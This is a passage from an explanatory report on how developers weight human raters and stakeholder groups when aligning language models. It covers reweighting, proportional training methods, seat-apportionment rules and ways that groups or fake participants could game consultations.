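where wᵢ is the weight of rater *i*, Nᵢ is the number of comparisons they made, ℓᵢⱼ is the loss on their *j*-th comparison, and Z is the sum of the weights. A rater with a weight of 3 pulls the model three times as hard as a rater with a weight of 1. Dividing by Nᵢ also matters. Without it, someone who made 200 comparisons would count ten times as much as someone who made 20.

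### Correcting an unrepresentative pool

Suppose groups A to E supply 70, 15, 10, 4 and 1 percent of the raters, and the developer wants to weight the groups by population. Each rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the raters.

| Group | Percent of population | Percent of raters | Weight per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53 | 70 | 0.76 |
| B | 25 | 15 | 1.67 |
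| C | 12 | 10 | 1.20 |
| D | 7 | 4 | 1.75 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |

Unequal weights make the result noisier, because a few people's quirks count for more. Statisticians measure this loss of precision by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Here it is 85 percent of the actual sample size, so 1,000 weighted raters are about as informative as 850 equally weighted ones. That loss is modest, but it is much larger if the developer wants shares based on the square root of population. Each of E's raters then needs a weight of 8.6, and the effective sample size falls to 48 percent of the actual one. A developer who plans to give small groups extra influence should recruit more people from them from the start.

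Weighting also cannot add information about E. In a pool of 1,000 raters, ten people represent E, and they may not be typical of the group. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. Within groups defined by gender, politics and ethnicity, agreement about toxicity scored between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

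Group membership still affected the models. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal amounts of data from contrasting groups. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberal raters' judgments did 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on conservative raters' judgments, and models trained on white raters' judgments did 4.7 points better than those trained on Black raters' judgments. On toxicity, models trained on women's judgments did 3.4 points better than those trained on men's. But the method of combining ratings had stronger effects. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 percent more than replacing the ratings of each answer with the majority's verdict. Even a developer that weighted its groups perfectly could lose much of the smaller groups' input by taking a majority vote on each answer.

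### Drawing a panel or reweighting everyone

Sana and colleagues tested two ways to make a pool of raters more representative of US adults, an approach they call Democratic Preference Optimization. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,394 people scored chatbot answers and gave demographic details.

One version draws a panel by lot, as a citizens' assembly does, under quotas for seven attributes including religion, education and age. The lottery gives the rater least likely to be chosen as high a chance as the quotas allow. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members, and training used only their 5,737 comparisons. The other version keeps all 1,394 raters and 57,750 comparisons but weights each rater by their chance of being on the panel. Averaged over many draws, the two versions have the same loss, because a rater with a 20 percent chance of selection is on the panel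 in a fifth of the draws in the first version and always counts at a fifth of full weight in the second.

The researchers trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them against the 75 principles of the public constitution from Collective Constitutional AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers five times. With the largest model, the panel version beat training on everyone's unweighted comparisons 61.8 percent of the time, and the reweighted version did so 52.0 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 50.6 to 53.4).

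It is odd that two methods with the same average loss did so differently. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel, so luck may explain the result. Repetition also differed, because every model trained for the same number of steps, which meant two passes through the full dataset but about 20 through the panel's much smaller one. The second-place model also trained on a small dataset, PRISM's own sample of 230 US raters. When the researchers shortened training on the small datasets to equalise how far the models had moved, the order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, but the panel's comparisons still got about 12 passes. A model trained on 145 randomly chosen raters would have helped separate the effect of representativeness from that of repetition, but none of the five models was trained that way.

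The reweighted version is the cleaner test because it used the same data for the same number of passes as the baseline. But part of its small gain may come from dividing by Nᵢ, which stops prolific raters from dominating.

Human judges might also have ranked the answers differently from GPT-5.2, whose five rankings mostly agreed with each other but show only that it was consistent. PRISM had recruited only 56 of the 145 panel members in the United States, so the panel matched American quotas for religion and age partly with people from Britain and elsewhere, whose views on American controversies may be quite different.

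### How a 60 percent majority wins every time

Suppose 60 percent of raters dislike emojis and 40 percent enjoy them. Peters (2024) uses this example in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* to show what happens when a developer combines several raters' rankings separately for each prompt. Answers with emojis lose on every prompt, so the training data always favors answers without them, and the preferences of the 40 percent have no effect.

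Keeping each rater's comparison helps less than one might expect. If DPO training runs until the loss stops falling, the odds that the model gives one answer over another are

(odds in the starting model) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where *p* is the weighted share of raters who prefer the first answer, and β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. When β is 1 and the starting model has no preference, the model's answers match the raters' proportions. But developers often use a much lower value. Sana and colleagues used 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to the tenth power and turns a 60–40 split into about 98–2.

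The same formula shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose a user asks the model to criticise a religious leader by name, and the starting model is as likely to comply as to decline. Suppose also that the raters split as their groups did on the proposed rule for such requests, where support for complying rose from 30 percent in A to 90 percent in E.

| Weights | Weighted judgments for complying | Model complies, β = 1 | Model complies, β = 0.1 |
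|---|---|---|---|
| None (raters as recruited) | 41% | 41% | 3% |
| Population | 48% | 48% | 28% |
| Square root of population | 56% | 56% | 92% |

These figures are only a guide, because real training usually stops earlier and what a model learns from one prompt affects its answers to others. They do suggest that training can magnify small differences in the weights.

Peters proposes tracking each rater across prompts. Each prompt becomes a round of voting, and Phragmén's rule gives more say to raters who have been on the losing side so far. If the same 30 percent of raters agree on an answer in every round, they approve of the result in at least 30 percent of the rounds. In the emoji example, about 40 percent of the final labels would favour emojis.

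This requires datasets that record who made each judgment. Tracking raters' past wins and losses is also hard when each rater sees only a few prompts. Peters warns that proportionality could go "missing" later, when the developer fits the reward model or trains the language model on it. Under the formula above, if labels favour emojis on 40 percent of prompts, and those prompts look like all the others, training assigns emojis a slightly negative value and removes nearly all of them. The proposal is more likely to work if the minority wins on a recognisable kind of prompt, such as casual conversation.

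Peters also points out that raters' choices mix taste with judgments of quality. If 40 percent of raters believe something false, the model should not repeat it 40 percent of the time. A developer would have to separate questions of fact from questions of value before applying a proportional rule, but many prompts involve both.

### Population-proportional alignment

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds proportionality into the model's output instead of the labels. It aims for the model to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. The method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, because it infers limits on the groups' sizes from people's comparisons of answers.

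The method compares each answer with every other answer and finds the lowest share of raters who prefer it in any comparison. The share of raters who rank the answer first cannot exceed this limit, because those raters prefer it in every comparison. The model then gives each answer with a probability proportional to its limit.

Suppose someone asks for an opinion of their novel, and the answer can be blunt, balanced or gentle. People who want a blunt or gentle answer would settle for a balanced one. Those who want a balanced answer prefer blunt to gentle.

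| Answer | Rank it first | Lowest support in a comparison | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 45% | 45% (against balanced) | 37.5% |
| Balanced | 35% | 55% (against blunt) | 45.8% |
| Gentle | 20% | 20% (against either) | 16.7% |

Standard training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model would always give the balanced answer, which has the best average rank. Under the new method, every answer gets at least 83 percent of its supporters' share. That figure is one divided by 1.2, the sum of the limits, so a developer can calculate it from the data. With only two answers, the limits always add up to 1, so the method is exactly proportional. With more answers, no method that uses only the comparisons can be exactly proportional, because populations with different favourites can produce identical data.

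Kim and colleagues also limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. If the group makes up a share *w* of the population and its favourite answer has limit *u*, lying can raise that answer's probability to at most

u / (u + 1 − w)

which is never more than (w + 1)/2. In the example, people who want a blunt answer could pretend to like gentle answers more than balanced ones. This cuts the limit for balanced from 55 to 35 percent and raises the probability of a blunt answer from 37.5 to 45 percent, the most the formula allows. They have lied, but only to get their exact share.

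The simpler bound is much looser for small groups. Under it, E's 3 percent could push their favourite to 51.5 percent, but E could get close to that only if nearly everyone else already preferred E's favourite in every comparison. If the answer's limit is E's own size, 3 percent, E cannot raise the answer's probability above that by lying.

Standard training has no such limit. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, 45 percent of raters favour an answer that loses narrowly to their second choice. These raters can raise the probability of their favourite from 0 to 100 percent by ranking their second choice last.

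Proportionality conflicts with the principle that an answer should always win if a majority prefers it to each alternative. When people split 60 to 40 between two answers, the majority's answer must win every time under that principle but only some of the time under proportionality, so no method can satisfy both. Kim and colleagues add a setting that gradually shifts the method from proportional output to always choosing the answer with the highest limit.

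The method was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. At the fully proportional setting, every movie got at least 49 percent of its supporters' share, while the minimum under standard training was 0. But the method's choice beat a randomly chosen movie in only 60 percent of comparisons, down from 78 percent. The average gain from manipulation was 0.061 under standard training and 0.0009 with the new method at a moderate setting.

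The results were weaker with a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. In the table, the win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model wins against the original model. Proportionality is the fraction of its due share that a group's favourite received, for the group where that fraction was lowest.

| Test | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, DPO | Proportionality, proportional | Proportionality, DPO |
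|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours | 0.616 | 0.857 | 0.088 | 0.000 |
| Level of expertise | 0.761 | 0.770 | 0.143 | 0.132 |
| Style | 0.840 | 0.848 | 0.501 | 0.379 |

On colours, the method's win rate fell a lot, and at least one group still got less than a tenth of its share. The tradeoff was better on style, where proportionality rose by about a third and the win rate hardly fell. None of these tests used real people's preferences. The researchers generated the colour rankings at random, and GPT-4.1 made the other comparisons and sorted the answers into groups.

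Some fall in the win rate is unavoidable, since it counts comparisons and the majority wins most of them. But the fall also reflects a real loss, because fewer requests are satisfied. If 60 percent of users want one answer and 40 percent want another, a model that always sides with the majority satisfies 60 percent of requests. A model that mixes the answers 60–40 without knowing who is asking satisfies only 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The total falls because the minority's gain of 40 percentage points is spread over fewer people than the majority's equal loss.

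Mixing also works badly for refusals. A model that complies with 48 percent of requests to criticise religious leaders has an 86 percent chance of complying at least once in three tries. If the requests are dangerous, mixing in effect permits them for anyone willing to ask again. Proportional output makes more sense for style, poems and lists of recommendations, where variety does no harm.

### One scoring rule for every decision

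A random mixture is also hard to explain to users, so a developer may prefer a fixed rule that scores answers by features such as length, warmth and caution. Each rater would weight the features differently, and the developer would have to combine these weights into a single rule. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether such a rule can be proportional over many decisions.

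Averaging everyone's weights, the obvious method, can make a minority lose every comparison. If 60 percent of people want longer answers and 40 percent want shorter ones just as strongly, the average always favours longer answers.

Baharav and colleagues instead treat each person's weights as an arrow and average the angles. Their rule, the angular mean, chooses the arrow that minimises the population-weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows. With two opposed groups of 60 and 40 percent, the chosen arrow lies 72 degrees from the majority's and 108 degrees from the minority's. If the answers' features vary equally in every direction, agreement falls steadily from 100 percent at 0 degrees to 0 percent at 180 degrees, so the majority agrees with the rule on 60 percent of comparisons and the minority on 40 percent. They prove that under this assumption, every group agrees with the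 rule at least as often as its share of the population requires.

The proof is impressive, but the guarantee is weak. An arrow 72 degrees from "longer" puts about three times as much weight on an unrelated feature, such as formality, as on length. The two groups get their proportional agreement largely because the rule decides most comparisons by a feature neither group cares about. A rule that ignored length would agree with each group half the time, which is more than the minority's proportional share.

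In tests on people's views about self-driving cars, kidney allocation and food donation, all the rules performed about equally because people gave similar weights to the features. To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features on which people differed most. The self-driving data covered 137 people, so each person was due agreement on less than 1 percent of comparisons. Averaging the weights gave the worst-off person 0.4 times that share, and the angular mean gave them 1.9 times, which is still only about 1.4 percent. A voting rule that adjusts its weights within each set of options gave the worst-off person 30 times the share, or 22 percent. None of the tests involved a language model.

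### Giving more weight to groups the model serves badly

The methods so far base a group's influence on its size. Another approach gives more weight to the groups least satisfied with the model. In MaxMin-RLHF, the developer fits a separate reward model for each group, and each training step improves the score of the group whose score is currently lowest. If that group is E, which makes up 3 percent of the population, E alone determines the step.

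Weighting by headcount gives people equal influence and accepts that some will like the result less, whereas protecting the worst-off group assumes that groups are owed equal results, even if this requires unequal influence. Under the second approach, a group that has unusual views or is hard to please can hold the largest share of influence throughout training.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a less drastic version. They keep a running score *h* between 0 and 1 for how well the model has matched each group so far, and set the group's weight in proportion to

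e^((1 − h) / 0.1)

If groups A to E had scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, their weights would be 6, 10, 16, 26 and 43 percent. The weights change during training, and the method returns to a plain average once the groups' scores are nearly equal. The weights do not depend on population, so the plain average gives each group an equal share.

Researchers trained a small model, Gemma-2B, to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions. Adaptive weights made little difference on the main measure, where the worst-served country did equally well under adaptive weights, a plain average and the worst-off rule. When the model ranked the possible answers, adaptive weights raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.61 but lowered the worst-served country's score from 0.47 to 0.45.

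A revised version, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), reports better results. It covers three small models and adds a survey of American demographic groups. Adaptive weights improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28 percent over a plain average. They also usually raised that score more than the worst-off rule did, probably because under that rule the model learns from only one group at a time and misses what it could learn from the others. The exceptions include the smallest model on the American survey, whose average score was 0.823 under the worst-off rule and 0.780 under adaptive weights.

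Predicting survey answers is an easy case for compromise, since a forecast of 50 percent can be fairly close to both 40 and 60. A model that must either comply with a request or refuse it has no such middle ground. The groups' target answers were themselves predictions, made by another model that fills gaps in the survey data.

Methods that fit a separate reward model to each group also struggle with small groups, because ten raters provide very little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) addresses this by learning traits that the groups share, so that data from large groups helps predict what small ones want. On a movie-review sentiment task where the minority supplied 1 percent of the data, this raised the minority's average score by 16.5 percent compared with MaxMin-RLHF. E may benefit more from better use of its ten raters' judgments than from tripling their weight.

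### When an AI model does the judging

Developers increasingly use AI models instead of human raters to compare answers, as in Constitutional AI. Choosing the answer that best serves several groups requires judging both how well each answer serves each group and how much each group counts. A model asked to make this choice usually does both at once, without stating the weights.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, find that these hidden weights are unstable. They reworded each of 60 travel plans, for groups of two to eight people, in 55 ways that left the plan unchanged, and three AI judges scored every version. In one case, discussing the travellers in a different order raised a plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5 with a Gemini judge. Scores from a DeepSeek judge ranged from 3.5 to 8.3 across five orderings. For plans of medium or high quality, rewording caused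 nearly twice as much variance in scores with eight travellers as with two.

To measure the weights directly, Zheng and colleagues had the Gemini judge output a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveller. With eight travellers, changes in the weights typically moved a plan's total by 14 percent of the normal spread between versions, and by 38 percent in the worst 5 percent of cases. These changes accounted for only 2 to 7 percent of the overall variance, so most of the instability came from the satisfaction scores. But errors in the weights matter most when a plan satisfies some people but not others, which is when the weights ought to be most reliable.

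The remedy is to fix the weights before the judge sees any answer. With equal fixed weights, the variance rose by 20 percent as the group grew from two to eight travellers, compared with 58 percent when the judge chose the weights. Zheng and colleagues prefer to give more weight to travellers whose needs are harder to meet, which was about as stable as equal weighting. In their illustration, one traveller has four strict requirements and gets a weight of 0.67. A plan that serves this person badly scores 0.55 out of 1, whereas it would score 0.72 with equal weights.

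They then trained a 30-billion-parameter travel-planning model with the full method. It scored 7.07 for overall group benefit, compared with 6.50 for a model trained on a judge's single overall score, and was fairer to individual travellers. The method checks facts with software and scores each traveller separately, so fixed weights were not the only change.

Nobody has shown that the same problem arises with nations or religions, but a developer can easily guard against it by asking the judge to score how well an answer serves each of the five groups, one at a time. The developer can then combine the scores itself, using the groups' population shares as fixed weights. Basing weights on need would be riskier, because a group could gain influence by listing more strict requirements.

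## Testing whether groups gain by splitting, merging or overstating their size

A group may be able to win extra seats by splitting, merging with another group or overstating its size. Before adopting a rule, a developer can find out how much this matters by recalculating the allocation after each plausible split, merger or change in reported size and recording who gains.

Testing splits and mergers on the 20-seat panel takes 15 calculations per method, five in which one group splits in half and ten in which two groups merge. The table shows when the groups involved end up with more or fewer seats than before.

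| Method | Merging gains a seat | Merging loses a seat | Halving gains a seat | Halving loses a seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Hondt | Any pair without A | Never | Never | D |
| Sainte-Laguë | C with D | Never | D | E |
| Adams | Never | Any pair without A | A, B, E | Never |

Under d'Hondt, D and E have one seat between them. If they merge into a single group with 10 percent of the population, they get two, and A drops from 12 to 11. The same merger changes nothing under Sainte-Laguë. Adams's method has the opposite weakness to d'Hondt, because groups can gain by splitting. If A splits into halves of 26.5 percent, each half gets five seats, so A goes from nine seats to ten and C loses one.

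More generally, as Janson notes, groups can never lose by merging under d'Hondt, can never gain by it under Adams, and can do either under Sainte-Laguë. Joint party lists are or have been common in many countries that use d'Hondt, especially where constituencies are small.

The partners still have to divide the seats they win. If D and E share their two seats by d'Hondt, D takes both, because 7 ÷ 2 is more than E's 3. E has helped D win a second seat but gets none itself. Janson calculates, without a full proof, that partners split the average gain in proportion to their sizes. A group therefore does best with a small partner, provided the partner is large enough to affect the result.

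### The average gain from a merger

For two groups with shares *p* and *q* of the population, Janson proves that the average gain from merging is

(β − ½)(1 − p − q)

seats, where β is again the fraction above which the method rounds up. For D and E under d'Hondt, this is ½ × 0.9, or 0.45 of a seat. A merger of two groups under d'Hondt gains either one seat or none, so D and E would gain on about 45 percent of panel sizes. A and B together would gain on only 11 percent. Under Adams the same figures are losses.

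The formula follows from the pot-and-ladle account of size bias, in which each group puts half a seat into the pot under d'Hondt. Two groups that merge put in half a seat between them instead of half a seat each, so they put in half a seat less. But this also makes the pot half a seat smaller, so they take out less, by a fraction *p* + *q* of that half seat. The other groups lose seats in proportion to their size. When D and E merge, A loses 0.27 of a seat on average, B 0.13 and C 0.06.

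For Sainte-Laguë β is ½, so the average gain is zero. But a group that knows the numbers can work out whether it would gain in its own case. C is due 2.4 seats and D is due 1.4, so they get two and one when the method rounds them separately. Together they are due 3.8 and get four. Two groups due 1.6 seats each would normally get four seats apart and three together, so they would lose by merging.

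Janson's average also describes large panels, on which every group is due many seats. On a small panel, a group can gain seats under Sainte-Laguë by splitting. Suppose A splits into 14 groups of 3.8 percent. Each is due about three quarters of a seat but gets a whole one, so A gets 14 seats in total instead of 11. B falls to three seats and E gets none. Under d'Hondt, the same split would cut A from 12 seats to ten.

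### Weights that reward splitting

Degressive rules give small groups more influence per person, so a large group has a reason to split into several small ones. Under square-root weights, A has 36.2 percent of the total weight, but if it splits in half, its two parts together have 44.5 percent. With Sainte-Laguë rounding, the split raises A's seats from seven to nine, and B and D lose one each.

In general, splitting a group into *k* equal parts multiplies its weight, before rescaling, by √k, because each of the *k* parts has 1/k of the people and therefore 1/√k of the original weight. If A splits into four parts, its combined share returns to about 53 percent, close to its share of the population. If every group kept splitting until all the parts were the same size, each part would have the same weight, so influence would again be proportional to headcount despite the degressive formula,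 and the list of groups would be very long.

Equal weights are even more vulnerable to splitting, because dividing a group into *k* parts multiplies its weight relative to each other group by *k*. A starts with a fifth of the influence, and has a third after splitting into two and half after splitting into four. This can also happen unintentionally inside a model. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of methods for representing disagreement, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) consider systems that combine predictions from several components, each representing a perspective. They point out that under equal weighting, dividing one perspective into two can raise its influence even though no human has changed their mind. Population weights avoid this only if the components divide up the population properly and each weight matches the share of people its component represents.

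### Fixing the list of groups

The simplest defence is to settle the list of groups before announcing the formula, and to refuse changes until the next scheduled review. Official categories, such as countries, help because groups can't easily change them to gain seats. But official lists reflect old political decisions, and for some kinds of group, such as religious traditions, there is no list that everyone accepts.

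Where subdivisions are in dispute, the developer can allocate seats in two stages, first giving each broad family of groups its seats and then letting the branches of that family divide them. A church that splits can then take seats only from other branches of its own religion. The dispute is then over the list of families, which is shorter and probably easier to defend. Under d'Hondt, the developer should also say whether groups may form alliances, since some will do so once they see that an alliance can win them extra seats.

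None of this works for opinion groups, which a developer cannot fix in advance because they emerge only from the votes. Huang and colleagues used a standard procedure that places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and then groups them into clusters. A developer can fix only the software's settings beforehand.

Adding a group later can also change how many seats the others get. When Oklahoma became a state in 1907, Congress enlarged the House by the number of seats Oklahoma was due, intending to leave the other states' seats unchanged. *The Census and the Second Law* (2017) recounts that recalculating the apportionment nevertheless moved a seat from New York to Maine. With a divisor method, every other group keeps the seats it had if the newcomer gets exactly the number the developer added for it.

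### Minimum sizes

A developer can discourage fragmentation by requiring each group to have at least, for example, 5 percent of the population, which is equivalent to one seat on a panel of 20. A could then not present itself as 14 groups of 3.8 percent, and D could not split. The drawback is that E would get no seat. Under Sainte-Laguë, its seat would go to C.

A minimum also means that a few votes can decide whether a party gets any seats. *How to Tamper with a Parliament* measures how much an outsider could gain from this by changing a limited number of votes to win as many seats as possible for one party. In a single nationwide district, a computer can quickly find the smallest set of changes needed, even with many parties, under d'Hondt, Sainte-Laguë or largest remainder.

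The researchers tested this on elections in Austria, Israel and the Netherlands, all of which use d'Hondt. They let the outsider change 0.25 percent of the votes to help the largest party, and they varied the threshold. At most thresholds the party gained one seat or none, in line with the expected gain of about 0.25 percent of the seats. But at certain thresholds the same number of votes won it an extra 3.3 percent of the seats in the Netherlands, 4.4 percent in Austria and 12.5 percent in Israel, where about 12,000 votes won 15 of the 120 seats.

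The jumps occur when some party is just above the threshold. The outsider takes a few of its votes, so it drops out and all its seats become available to others. Someone who wants to harm the largest party instead lifts a small party over the threshold. These are worst cases, and the researchers chose the thresholds themselves rather than using the ones the countries had set. They also require exact knowledge of the votes. Simple strategies, such as taking votes from every other party in proportion, often needed noticeably more changes to win one seat. For the largest Dutch party, they needed five to six and a half times as many.

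Tampering with an election took fewer changed votes when it was divided into districts. When the researchers merged Poland's 41 districts into 21, the number of changed votes needed per extra seat rose to about 2.4 times the original. More districts mean more rounding decisions, and so a better chance that one of them is close. This is another reason for a developer with ten topic panels to allocate their seats together instead of rounding each panel separately.

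These results carry over to an AI consultation only if the participants determine the groups' sizes. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people which group they belong to and drops any group below 5 percent. If 52 people choose group D, persuading three of them to choose another group removes D from the panel. If the sizes come from a census, those three people's answers don't affect D's size.

The researchers propose giving a second chance to voters whose party falls below the threshold, by transferring their votes to the qualifying party they like best. A developer could do the same for E's members by asking which other group they would join. This seems worth doing because they would still count. The proposal also makes the cheapest campaign hard to compute in general, but that gives little protection on a panel with five groups, where an attacker could try the options.

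Someone who can remove a group from the list may have even more influence. *Coalition Tactics* (Barr, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies attempts to help an alliance of parties. Its example has 75 voters and a threshold of 15 percent. One party in the alliance has 20 votes and another has 10, which is too few to qualify, so the alliance gets 31 percent of the votes that count. Removing one opposing party sends its 25 voters to their second choices, which are all in the alliance. The party that had 10 votes now has 30, and the alliance's share rises to 73 percent.

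Barr and colleagues prove that finding the best voters to add or remove is easy for a computer, but finding the best parties to add or remove is either pointless or, in general, very hard. This difficulty offers little protection when the list of stakeholder groups is short, because an organiser who deletes a group and tells its members to pick another can work out the effect by hand.

### Overstated counts

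The test for false counts is how much each group would have to overstate its size to win another seat. The table shows this overstatement for the 20-seat panel, as a percentage of the group's true size, assuming all other groups report their true sizes.

| Group | D'Hondt | Sainte-Laguë | Adams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 21 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 11 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 56 |
| D | 26 | 8 | 71 |
| E | 47 | 152 | 100 |

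Under Sainte-Laguë, C needs an extra 5 percent and D an extra 8 percent. A religion's membership figures could easily be wrong by that much. Under Adams, A needs only 2 percent. The percentage needed depends on how close a group is to the next rounding point, so no method is safest for every group. The developer should check most carefully the counts of groups with small figures in the table under its chosen method.

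Honest counting errors can have the same effect. After the 2020 census, New York was due 26.56 seats in the US House and received 26. According to Gölz and colleagues, the state, with a population of 20.2 million, would have kept its 27th seat with 89 more residents. They cite estimates that it would have kept the seat if response rates had been even. A similarly close result led Utah to sue after the 2000 census.

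If a lottery gives each group its exact share on average, a small change in a group's size has only a small effect on its expected seats. With 89 more residents, New York's expected seats would have risen by about 0.0001. On the 20-seat panel, an exaggeration of just over 8 percent wins D a whole extra seat under Sainte-Laguë, but in a lottery it raises D's expected seats only from 1.4 to about 1.5. D still gains by exaggerating, but the gain is roughly proportional to the exaggeration, and small errors matter too little to justify a lawsuit.

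Another approach is to charge groups for influence. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers several groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of adapting a language model. Each group reports its size and preferences. The provider trains the model to maximise the groups' total satisfaction, weighted by reported size, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without a charge, a group could gain influence by overstating its size.

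Sun and colleagues add a payment based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard tool from auction theory. Each group pays for the loss its participation causes the others. A group that exaggerates its size gets a model closer to its wishes, but its payment rises by at least as much as its benefit, so its best policy is to report its true size whatever the other groups do.

This could work for hospitals or the departments of a company. It is poorly suited to a public consultation because it assumes everyone values money equally, and a poor country would have to pay to be heard. Official counts are a better defence than prices against groups overstating their populations.

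### The Balinski–Young theorem

Population changes can produce odd results even when every count is correct. In 1900 Virginia had 1,854,184 people and Maine had 694,466. Over the next year Virginia grew by 1.07 percent and Maine by 0.67 percent, yet the largest-remainder method would have moved a seat from Virginia to Maine.

A method is population monotone if a group whose population holds steady or grows never loses a seat while another group whose population holds steady or shrinks gains one. The Balinski–Young theorem shows that no population monotone method always gives every group its exact share rounded up or down.

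Michel Balinski and Peyton Young's original proof relied on further conditions, such as treating groups alike whatever their names. Gölz and colleagues prove the result without them, using an example in which a large group, L, and four small ones share ten seats. The table shows three possible populations, with exact seat shares in brackets.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 824 (8.24) | 824 (6.99) | 824 (9.02) |
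| W | 44 (0.44) | 222 (1.88) | 44 (0.48) |
| X | 44 (0.44) | 44 (0.37) | 44 (0.48) |
| Y | 44 (0.44) | 44 (0.37) | 1 (0.01) |
| Z | 44 (0.44) | 44 (0.37) | 1 (0.01) |

Suppose a method always stays within the rounded shares. The argument then runs as follows:

1. In the first population, L gets at most nine seats, so some small group has a seat. Call that group W.
2. In the second, L gets at most seven and W at most two, so one of the other three has a seat. Call it X.
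3. In the third, L gets at least nine, so at most one seat is left. L has gained since the second population without growing. X has not shrunk, so a sensible method must let X keep its seat, and W has none.
4. Now compare the third population with the first. W has lost its seat although its size is the same. If L had eight seats in the first, it has gained one. If L had nine, W held the only other seat, so X has gained one. Neither L nor X has grown, so the method has failed to respond sensibly.

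Varshney (2026) proves in *Quota and population monotonicity across house sizes are incompatible for apportionment* that the quota condition and population monotonicity are incompatible with four groups if the number of seats can also change between the populations. It is not known whether they are incompatible with four groups when the number of seats is fixed. With three groups, Sainte-Laguë satisfies both conditions.

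A developer with four or more groups therefore has to give something up. It can use a divisor method and accept that a group will occasionally fall outside its rounded share, or use largest remainder and accept an occasional result like Virginia's. Varshney points out that the theorem proves a failure must occur somewhere, but not how often. *New Combinatorial Insights for Monotone Apportionment* (2024) notes that, under basic conditions of symmetry and exactness, only divisor methods respond sensibly.

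Sainte-Laguë rarely breaches the rounded share. A perverse response to new counts is likely to cause more trouble than such a breach, because groups may dispute the counts after seeing the result. Gölz and colleagues describe a state that understates its population, waits for the outcome of a seat lottery, and reveals the true figure only if that would help. If every possible outcome of the lottery responds sensibly to population, the state does best by reporting its full population at the start, even if it is working with other states.

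Lotteries can also avoid part of the theorem if their probabilities respond sensibly, even when individual results do not. *Sampford Apportionment Satisfies Threshold Monotonicity* proves that one lottery gives every group its exact share on average, always gives each group its share rounded up or down, and meets a condition of this weaker kind. A stronger version of the condition, which compares two coalitions, is impossible with seven or more groups.

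### Fake participants

When a developer measures opinion by asking people directly, one actor can use several identities to be counted several times, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) observes that false identities are easier to control when the eligible population is fixed than on the open internet, where the organiser has to establish that each account belongs to a different person. Anthropic's 2023 exercise had some protection because a survey company recruited the participants, but an open website would have much less. Researchers who design online deliberation often leave the problem for later. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), which tests a way of choosing arguments for participants to read, lists resistance to fake identities among the things it assumed but did not demonstrate.

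When group weights come from official population figures, fake members cannot increase a group's weight, but they can still change what the group appears to want. Small groups are the easiest to distort. In the earlier pool of 1,000 raters, E had ten raters who shared 3 percent of the influence, while A had 700 who shared 53 percent. A fake rater who claims to belong to E gets about 0.27 percent of the total, compared with 0.08 percent for one who claims to belong to A. Weighting up an under-represented group gives impostors a reason to join it, so the developer should verify membership most strictly where each rater has the most weight.

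Group-aware consensus has a similar weakness. Suppose a statement has 34 votes, the average in Collective Constitutional AI, with 12 from the smaller opinion group and 22 from the larger. If nine in ten of each group agree, its score is 0.81, above the effective cut-off of 0.723. Two fake participants whom the software sorts into the smaller group could vote against it and lower the score to about 0.69, below the cut-off. It would take three in the larger group. Statements that survived moderation may have had more votes than average, and an attacker would need to get past the survey company and be shown the right statement. A developer can make this attack much harder by showing everyone a shorter list of statements.

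Attackers can also do harm by wasting the reviewers' time. Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens who proposed provisions for an AI constitution and disputed existing ones, and a committee of 50 that decided on both. Half the committee were developers, whom the researchers assumed to be honest, and half were citizens drawn by lot. In a "capture" attack, bad actors proposed harmful provisions. In a "dilution" attack, they mostly made harmless proposals but disputed every provision they reviewed.

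The process counted as robust if at least 95 percent of runs produced a constitution in which no more than a tenth of the provisions were harmful. It met that standard with up to 55 percent bad actors under capture and 80 percent under dilution. But averaged over all levels of attack, dilution left 2,737 items waiting at the end of a run, compared with 444 under capture, and only 40 percent of the harmless proposals got into the constitution, compared with 67 percent. The committee could handle only 20 items per round, and it had a backlog of 465 even when everyone was honest.

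Much of the robustness came from the developers' seats. When at least three quarters of the citizens were bad actors, the typical constitution was almost entirely harmless if developers held 75 percent of the committee, and almost entirely harmful if they held 25 percent or less. This follows largely from the assumption that developers are honest, because a committee with an honest majority is hard to capture. Giving developers 75 percent of the seats leaves the public with a quarter of the votes, and Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that reserving so many seats reduces citizens' real power. The protection also disappears if the developer wants to slant the result.

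## Testing whether groups gain by hiding what they want

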